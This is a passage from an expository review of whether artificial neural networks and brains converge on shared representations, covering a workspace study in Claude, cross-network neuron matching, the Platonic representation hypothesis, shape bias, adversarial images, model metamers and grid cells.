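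Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" there. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This resembles the theory's distinction between routine processing and flexible thought, but the test used only eight passages.

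A broader test gave a similar result. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

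The researchers tested several other properties from the theory:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many processes can use the same content | Apply the same swap, such as France for China, to different kinds of question | 76 of 192 answers changed as intended, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Limited capacity | Read out lists of unrelated words | About six of the words present across all layers, and one or two in any single layer |
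| Sudden entry | Blend the inputs for two countries in varying proportions | Early layers follow the blend; from about 38% of the way through, activity settles on one country |
| Broadcasting | Disable the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space directions | Reports of a concept inserted by the researchers fell from 54% to 9% |

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity in function, but only some in structure. They did not find clearly separate processors like those in the theory. Activity in the brain circulates through loops, whereas a transformer passes it through its layers once per token. They also take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Their claim about conscious access concerns only which information the model can report and reason with.

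The lens is approximate. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them.

Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic about the parallel between language models and brains. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing that brains and artificial systems both converge on. They had discussed drafts with Anthropic's team and proposed experiments that the original paper includes, so their commentary is not fully independent.

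Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, accept that some representations have a privileged role. They are less sure that these form a single, unified system. One part of a model might use certain J-space directions for arithmetic and another might use different ones for fiction, with little connection between them. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, which makes finding that they are influential less surprising. This weakens the evidence for broadcasting more than it weakens the evidence from the Spanish passages, where the same swap affected some tasks and not others.

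Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a simpler reason to expect some kind of working memory. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in several steps has to store the 7 somewhere, and a consistent format lets many later computations use it. Any system that reasons in steps could have the same need, so a working memory alone does not make a model especially brain-like. Nanda finds the evidence for such a memory convincing but declines to judge the analogy with a global workspace.

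With two colleagues, Nanda repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They reproduced several results, though some were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. In questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, unlike in Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For pairs such as France and Paris, one representation may largely contain the other, so the test cannot separate them. It is therefore uncertain how much of Claude's detailed structure other models share.

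The two systems may also store their contents differently. The J-space is a set of directions spread over ordinary units that also carry other information, as superposition would allow. The original brain theory predicted dedicated neurons, and Dehaene and Naccache still consider these likely. But they note hints of overlapping patterns in recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex, and they recommend larger recordings to find out which code the brain uses.

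## Agreement among networks and why it arises

If training leads networks and brains to the same features, it should also lead separately trained networks to the same features. Researchers can test this more thoroughly than they can compare a network with a brain, because they can record every neuron in both networks. They find that whole layers have somewhat similar geometry, but most individual neurons have no close counterpart in the other network.

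### Matching individual neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with roughly AlexNet's design on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. Each classified about 59% of new photographs correctly. For each neuron in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

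| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The simple filters in a network's first layer are easy to find in other networks, but most neurons in later layers are not.

A neuron without a counterpart in another network might still correspond to a combination of that network's neurons. To check, Li and colleagues fitted a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons from one network were enough to predict a neuron in another fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting had failed.

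In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues compared networks that differ much more. Their eight models included convolutional networks, transformers and image generators, some trained with labels or captions and others without. The researchers matched neurons by correlating their activity across images and positions within each image, and kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five best matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, including outlines, the colour red, heads and hands.

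Fifty concepts is few for networks with thousands of neurons. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so the best-correlated pair always passes, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues made chance matches less likely by requiring one neuron in an image generator to match a neuron in every other network. Later researchers found Rosetta neurons in language models too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples from four families of these models, the largest with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

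For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how many neurons recur. They chose favourable conditions, comparing five models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and computed for each neuron

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best match after a random rotation)

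The rotation mixes the other model's neurons together, so it shows how good a match would be if individual neurons had no special role. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 before rotation and 0.25 after has an excess of 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, although they acknowledged that no threshold is clearly right.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in the small version. These neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, and they usually responded to a recognizable feature, such as medical text or a comma just before the current word. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that disabling them made the model's predictions significantly worse, and that more than 80% of them stayed universal from one stage of training to the next.

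### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence concerns the geometry of representations rather than individual neurons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things, and in the analogy the shadows are photographs and sentences.

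Huh and colleagues measured agreement by nearest-neighbour overlap. They compared 78 vision networks, grouped by performance on VTAB, a set of 19 visual tasks. Networks in the stronger groups agreed more with one another. They then compared vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the images.

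The highest score was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With ten neighbours per input, the two models had an average of 1.6 neighbours in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since each neighbour chosen by one model would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing on the other's list. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

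Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks can appear more similar than they are, described in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider layers raise the scores of measures such as CKA because, with a limited number of inputs, activity in many dimensions correlates by chance. Depth can raise the reported score because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best result. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

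To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs so that each image no longer went with its own caption, then repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated networks exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, for example.

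Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured with nearest-neighbour overlap. Further tests suggested that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on these local relationships. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also states that the link between performance and similarity holds only for nearest-neighbour overlap.

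A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some convergence in the overall geometry, but the original evidence for it was clearly inflated. Comparisons with brains can be inflated in the same way. A deeper network has more layers from which to choose the best match to a brain area, which gives it an advantage unless researchers choose the layer using separate data.

Philosophers have objected to the claim that networks converge on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have aligned representations, but points out that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so it cannot be the representation that networks converge on. Knowledge of that distribution could be that representation, but the paper argues that Huh and colleagues do not explain what such knowledge would consist of.

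*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what a mental state represents. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Its responses are the same in both cases, so correlations cannot show which it represents. Close agreement between two networks therefore need not show what either represents. The problem does not affect the measured agreement, but concluding that the networks share a model of reality requires a further argument.

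### Whether brains share what networks share

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains also represent the structure of the world, whatever makes networks agree with one another should also make their representations more like those in brains. Evidence from image networks only partly supports this prediction, because their match to visual cortex rises with training and scale, then levels off.

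In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues tested the link between agreement among networks and their similarity to brains by selecting stimuli instead of networks. They developed a method for finding sentences and images on which high-performing networks agree strongly or weakly, then compared how well the networks matched brain responses to each set. If networks resemble brains because they have all converged on the same representations, the match should be better where the networks agree. Agreement should make little difference if each network resembles the brain in its own way.

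As predicted, networks matched the brain better on high-agreement stimuli than on low-agreement ones, for both language and vision. The researchers conclude that networks match brains because both have converged on the same representations. Selecting stimuli by agreement is a stronger test than correlating scores across existing networks, because the same networks appear in both conditions. But some inputs may be easier for any system to represent consistently. High-agreement stimuli could also produce more reliable brain responses, which would raise the match without any additional shared features. Comparing the noise ceilings of the two sets is therefore important.

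Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner asked whether the dimensions of activity that networks share with one another are also the ones they share with human visual cortex. Mahner, Lam and colleagues, including Bonner, report in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) that in earlier work, structure shared across models matched human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model.

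The 2026 study examined 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, the researchers calculated how similar it treats every pair of photographs, then approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions:

similarity of photographs i and j ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

The weights w are never negative. A dimension with large weights for animals, for instance, raises the similarity of a dog and a horse but adds almost nothing to that of a dog and a chair. The researchers paired each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored how consistently each dimension recurred, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect copy in every model.

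The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs of the same model typically scored 0.84, which can be treated as a ceiling, and the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. For each of 1,059 dimensions, volunteers looked at the photographs with the largest weights and judged what they had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by object or concept, such as animals or food.

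Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in macaque IT and people's similarity judgments, which supports a link between agreement among networks and agreement with brains. However, dimensions found in only one or a few models contributed just as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones. Much of what a typical vision network represents is therefore particular to that network, even if people find that part harder to interpret.

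People's brains may also share more than this method can show. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned fMRI responses from different people and found that their brains share many dimensions of activity, including ones with very little variance. The variance followed a regular pattern across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. Networks could agree with one another and with people on the 50 dimensions with the most variance and still differ from people on many of those with less.

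### The statistics of natural data

One explanation for convergence is that networks learn structure that is already in the data. If so, networks should agree when their data describe the same world, even if their designs and tasks differ, and should agree less when their data have less in common.

Huh and colleagues worked out an idealised case. They imagined a world of separate events in which pictures and words each record every event without losing information. They considered contrastive networks, which learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs chosen at random. For such a network, the best possible representation gives two inputs a and b an inner product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

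PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose beaches and boats each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, and their PMI would be log 1, or 0. If they appear together in 5% of scenes, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. The PMI is the same in photographs of the scenes as in descriptions of them, so a vision network and a language model should arrive at the same geometry.

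For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement learned by language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours, with similar ones close together.

Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so the idealised argument does not apply exactly. But it suggests that more detailed captions should increase agreement, as Huh and colleagues found. It can also explain why geometry matches better than individual neurons do, since rotating a network's activity can change each neuron's response but leaves every inner product unchanged. If the argument held fully, however, the distances between inputs would agree too, and Gröger and colleagues found agreement only about which inputs are neighbours.

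Other results also suggest that data matters. Sparse coding produces edge filters from natural images without any task, and Conwell and colleagues found that training images affected the match to human visual cortex more than architecture did. Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks had almost no universal dimensions, so the architecture and the test photographs alone are not enough to produce them.

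In the same study, differences in training data did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. Training data could still matter, because nearly all the models learned from ordinary photographs, which may have the same relevant statistics in every collection. A better test would use very different images, such as the satellite and microscope images that Raugel and colleagues used. Networks trained on those images still became more brain-like, but less so than networks trained on ordinary photographs.

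### Hard tasks with few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that networks converge because their tasks are difficult. Many different networks can solve an easy task, but few can solve a hard one, so two networks that both succeed at a hard task are likely to be similar. They called this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions falls as difficulty rises. Huh and colleagues make a related argument that a representation has to satisfy more constraints if it works for many tasks. Both arguments imply that agreement should increase with difficulty and performance.

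Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match apart from order and scale. Layers can normally be weakly aligned without their neurons matching, because the linear map can be a rotation. The theorems show that the nonlinear step between layers can rule out such rotations.

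Suppose network A has two neurons whose inputs are (x, y), and network B has the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees, (0.707(x − y), 0.707(x + y)). Before the rectifier, a linear map converts one into the other perfectly. Now consider the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in A. The rectifier turns both into (0, 0) in A, but in B they become (0, 0) and (0.707, 0). A linear map cannot send the same point to two different points, so none can convert A's activity into B's after the rectifier. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the rectifier, the neurons it affects must match individually.

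The theorem gives a minimum for the share of matching neurons:

share of A's neurons with a match ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m is the smallest number of neurons with nonlinear responses that any such network needs to do the task this well. If d is 100 and m is 60, at least 60% of the layer's neurons must match. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure the task's difficulty.

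Another theorem assumes only weak alignment at a late layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant neurons, then the neurons of each earlier layer must match as well. Exceptions are so rare that weights chosen at random would almost never produce one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

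That conclusion depends on conditions that nobody has shown to hold. Training does not choose weights at random, so it might favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi also say it is an open question whether networks and brains are minimal, though they suggest that evolution may favour minimal brains because such brains use less energy.

The matching experiments give reason for doubt. In the fourth layer of Li's networks, 92% of neurons had no good counterpart, although the networks shared a design and a difficult task. In transformers, the theory predicts that individual neurons will match inside the small feedforward networks within each layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared those neurons in GPT-2, and only 1–4% counted as matches. Their strict threshold may have excluded most matches. If it didn't, either m / d is much lower in GPT-2 than the moderate or high values that Yamins and Nayebi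 suspect are common in trained networks, or the networks are not aligned closely enough for the theorem to apply.

Evidence is mixed on whether harder tasks make networks more alike. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar, even as their weights became more different. Among the 78 vision networks that Huh and colleagues compared, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with each other. But Mahner and colleagues found that performance did not explain how many universal dimensions a model has. These last two results may conflict because Huh and colleagues counted nearest neighbours, while Mahner and colleagues decomposed the similarities among all the photographs.

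Research on grid cells shows why task difficulty needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether networks converge. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks could learn to track their own position without developing grid-like cells. A defender of contravariance could reply that the task was too easy to force one solution, but without an estimate of m, they could say the same whenever networks fail to converge. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by removing neurons or narrowing layers until performance drops, but they have not yet done so.

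### A bias toward simple solutions

A large network can fit the same data in many ways, so the difficulty of a task may not be enough to explain why networks agree. Huh and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. If so, networks with different starting weights should reach similar solutions, and larger networks should agree more.

Model size has less effect than this predicts. Mahner and colleagues found that it did not explain universal dimensions, and Gröger and colleagues showed that much of the apparent effect of scale came from the measures used. Neighbour overlap still increased with scale after their correction, but larger language models usually also perform better, so performance could equally explain the increase.

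Theories of training explain this agreement in more detail. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) argues that learning is irreversible in that it gradually erases information about the starting weights. Under its assumptions, two networks end up with perfectly aligned representations even if they are trained on differently transformed versions of the data. In an experiment with two six-layer networks trained on images of handwritten digits, every layer of one became aligned with every layer of the other. *When Representations Align* (2024) also looks for universality in how learning proceeds. It uses an effective theory, which describes a system's overall behaviour without following every part.

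*Neural Thermodynamics* also proves that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to representations that are not universal. Huh and colleagues, however, list it among the causes of simplicity, and therefore of convergence. Weight decay may still make solutions simpler, but then simpler solutions are not always more widely shared. Researchers could test which effect dominates in practice by training otherwise identical networks with different amounts of weight decay and comparing their agreement.

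Alignment between every pair of layers also fits poorly with comparisons to brains, in which successive layers match successive visual areas. A theory of the ventral stream has to explain these differences between stages as well as the agreement between systems.

### Common ancestry

Convolutional networks may resemble the visual cortex, and one another, because engineers copied parts of their design from the cortex. If so, networks with a different design should agree less with convolutional networks and match brains less well.

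Most of the evidence goes against this. Vision transformers have no built-in counterpart to simple and complex cells, yet they develop curve detectors and share Rosetta neurons with convolutional networks. Conwell and colleagues found that the two designs predict responses in human visual cortex about equally well. Mahner's 162 models included 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and nine MLP-Mixers, which combine image patches without convolutional filters or attention. Architecture did not explain how universal the models' dimensions were. Language models resemble the visual cortex even less in their design, but they still predict some of its responses to photographs.

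Copying the brain's structure helps early in training. In Gokce and colleagues' study, CORnet-S's brain-like loops gave it an advantage over transformers, but only while training data were scarce.

People influence networks through their goals and the training data, as well as through architecture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want AI systems to perform and reason like humans, and that this may steer the field towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. People also take the training photographs, usually with an object of interest in clear view, and choose their categories or captions. Even a transformer designed independently of the visual cortex therefore learns from data shaped by human vision.

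Researchers could reduce the influence of human selection by training networks on unlabeled, uncaptioned video from cameras that move without a human operator. If these networks agreed with one another and with visual cortex as well as networks trained on photographs do, human selection could not be the main cause of the agreement. If they still agreed with one another but agreed less with visual cortex, they would have converged on something other than what people see.

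## Tests in which networks and brains come apart

Most evidence that networks and brains share representations comes from ordinary photographs and sentences. Many properties occur together in these, so two systems can match while relying on different properties. Researchers have therefore built images that separate such properties or test what a network is insensitive to, and networks often respond to these images very differently from people.

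### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

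shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gives the shape category for 20 images, the texture category for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

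The Circuits researchers found curve detectors and circuits for dog heads in InceptionV1. A network can evidently contain features for shape and still base most of its answers on something other than shape, so finding a feature in both a network and a brain does not show that they use it the same way.

The last row of the table suggests that the training images are a cause. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could not relate parts of an image more than 9 pixels apart. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can classify most of them without learning whole shapes. When the researchers repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture uninformative, the same kind of network reached only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs learned to rely much more on shape.

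Later researchers found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer puts texture on the background as well as the object. The icons people clicked to answer also showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The small pieces still contain plenty of texture, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept more of its accuracy. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts. Texture may still matter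 more than the 80% figure suggests, because by their own measure the smoothing removes only about half of it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the formula for shape bias gives the same score to a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% as to one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

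In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. Of two vision transformers with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on category labels scored 24% and the one trained on captions scored 78%. The best of the 86 models tested approached the human score. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on performance in this test.

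Models that combine vision and language have narrowed the gap on the original test without closing it. When Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues asked such models to name the object in each cue-conflict image, the models chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). Prompting for shape or texture could move one model's score between 49% and 72%, so part of the bias lies in how a model uses its visual information. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, also favour shape much more than conventional convolutional networks do.

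Harder tests still reveal large differences between networks and people. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used scenes whose contents form a hidden shape that people recognise easily. GPT-4o found the shape in 15% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even though the prompt told them to look for one. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures do not measure the gap in 2026.

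### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to change a network's answer. Making one resembles feature visualization, but it starts from a photograph and limits how much each pixel's value can change. With a limit of 2 on the usual 0–255 scale, the change is almost invisible but can turn a network's answer from "bear" to "truck".

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because it contains so many colour values. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in an image 224 pixels square, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. If every value changes by 2 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 301. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by less than 1. This is why a network can work despite ordinary noise and still fail on a carefully chosen pattern that looks no worse.

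People at first seemed immune to such patterns, but Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess which label a network had given to an image designed to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and networks was weak and partly reflected educated guesses from features such as colour. It fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in these studies also looked plainly artificial, which left open whether people respond to changes they would dismiss as noise.

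Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this with much smaller changes. In one experiment, they took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and made two versions, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked people which version looked more like a cat and, in other trials, which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the results.

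With a limit of 2 on the size of the image changes, people chose the version that the networks predicted in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose that version in 85.3% of trials. The effect on people was small, but it was statistically reliable across 389 participants and grew when the researchers allowed larger changes.

People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the patterns affect networks much more. The faint pattern can override the visible object in a network's classification, whereas people rarely misclassified the altered pictures when they saw them one at a time. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared sensitivity to subtle statistics of natural images, since patterns made with either convolutional networks or transformers swayed people. In a direct comparison, the transformer's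 patterns influenced people more, and they followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

Standard networks remain vulnerable to attacks. Lu and colleagues found that a strong attack reduced a conventionally trained network's accuracy to 11%, and that training with images degraded to resemble an infant's vision raised accuracy under attack to only 39%.

### Model metamers

Adversarial images reveal changes that affect a network but hardly affect people. Model metamers reveal the reverse, changes that are obvious to people but make no difference to a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start with a natural image x₀ and record the activity a(x₀) that it produces in one layer. They then take an image of random noise, x, and adjust its pixels to minimise

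D = ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

When D is close to zero, the two images produce almost the same activity in that layer. Every later layer gets its input from that layer, so the network's final answer is also the same. Earlier layers can still respond differently, so the two images can look quite different.

If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still be able to tell what a metamer shows. Feather and colleagues did not require the metamer to look identical to the original. That would have been an unfair test of a network trained only to name objects, because people can notice many differences that don't affect what an object is.

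People sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise. Training on repainted photographs did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise, so a preference for texture cannot explain the results.

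This was hard to foresee from prediction scores. Four of the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. To see how a network can score well and still differ from the brain, suppose a neuron responds to the brightness x on the left of an image, and a network unit responds to the average brightness of both sides, (x + y)/2. If x and y are equal in every test photograph, the unit predicts the neuron perfectly. But the unit gives the same response to (1, 1) and (0, 2), while the neuron's response drops from 1 to 0. A benchmark of natural photographs would never include the second image, but the metamer method searches for such cases.

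The claim that a network has learned to ignore the same things as the brain covers every image that the network treats as equivalent. These noise-like images therefore count against the claim, even though nobody encounters them in ordinary life. The network's scores on photographs remain valid as predictions for photographs, and it may not need human invariances to be useful.

People's ability to recognise one network's metamers correlated closely with other networks' ability to do so, so metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that much of what separates a network from people is peculiar to that network. Mahner and colleagues similarly found that vision models have many dimensions that few other models share. The metamer result is also compatible with a weaker form of universality, in which networks share some structure with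 brains but each also has much of its own.

Training networks to withstand adversarial images made their metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than natural images. Two networks that were about equally robust to attack differed considerably in how recognisable their metamers were, so robustness alone did not account for the improvement.

### Grid cells

The dispute over grid cells is about how a network acquires a brain-like feature. A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex that fires when an animal is at any of a set of locations, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Neuroscientists have long suspected that these cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

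Cueva and Wei reported in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) that networks develop grid-like units when they learn to track their location. Banino and colleagues described similar units in artificial agents that navigate virtual environments, and Sorscher and colleagues later proposed a theory of how the grid pattern arises. The results seemed to be strong evidence that networks and brains converge, because nobody had specified how individual units should respond.

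Whether these networks formed lattices depended heavily on how researchers trained them to report their position. The output can be a pair of coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires around one location. A simulated place cell can have a simple bump of activity or a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition. In Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of trained networks, first released in 2022, lattices formed only with the ring, and only for some ring sizes.

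The mathematics of the target explains why. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves, and a wave's k is 2π divided by its wavelength. The strength of each wave in the two kinds of target is

simple bump: exp(−σ²k²/2)

bump with a ring: exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

Here σ is the width of the simple bump. Subtracting a wider bump of width σ₂ from a narrower one of width σ₁ creates the ring. The first expression is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to a flat pattern. The second is zero at k = 0 and peaks at a particular wavelength, about 65 centimetres for widths of 10 and 20 centimetres.

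According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the network learns the strongest waves in the target. If its activity cannot be negative, it tends to combine three of them at 60 degrees to one another, which produces a triangular lattice. Doubling the target's two widths doubles the wavelength, so the researcher's choice of target largely determines the grid's spacing.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells appear in exactly the cases where the theory predicts them. This answers the charge that the result is a fluke, but it does not restore the original argument for convergence, because learning to track position was not enough to produce grid cells. The theory would explain the brain's grid cells only if the brain had a training signal with similar properties, and Schaeffer's group argued that the ring had little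 biological support.

A lattice can also arise in other ways. Schaeffer's group itself later trained networks without any position target and obtained grid cells with several spacings, as in animals. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grid cells from a small set of constraints. A lattice may therefore be a good solution to several problems, so finding one in a network would not show which problem the brain was solving. That question is still open, and *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews the competing theories.

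### Prediction or controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made a general argument from failures of this kind in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict both which mistakes people make and how their brains respond. Bowers and colleagues object that the datasets behind these claims do not isolate the features responsible for a good score, a problem that also produces the confounds in RSA and regression. They want researchers to judge models by whether they explain experiments that change one property at a time, including the many that psychologists have already done.

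The journal published the article with commentaries from other researchers. One group, including Martin Schrimpf, who helped to create Brain-Score, complained that Bowers and colleagues dismissed the leading models without offering alternatives and avoided the public benchmarks. That is a reasonable argument for continuing to work with those models, but the best available predictor can still be a poor explanation. In their response, Bowers and colleagues denied that a serious model of vision must be able to process any image. Researchers may learn more about a well-studied effect from a model that explains it than from a network that predicts everything moderately well.

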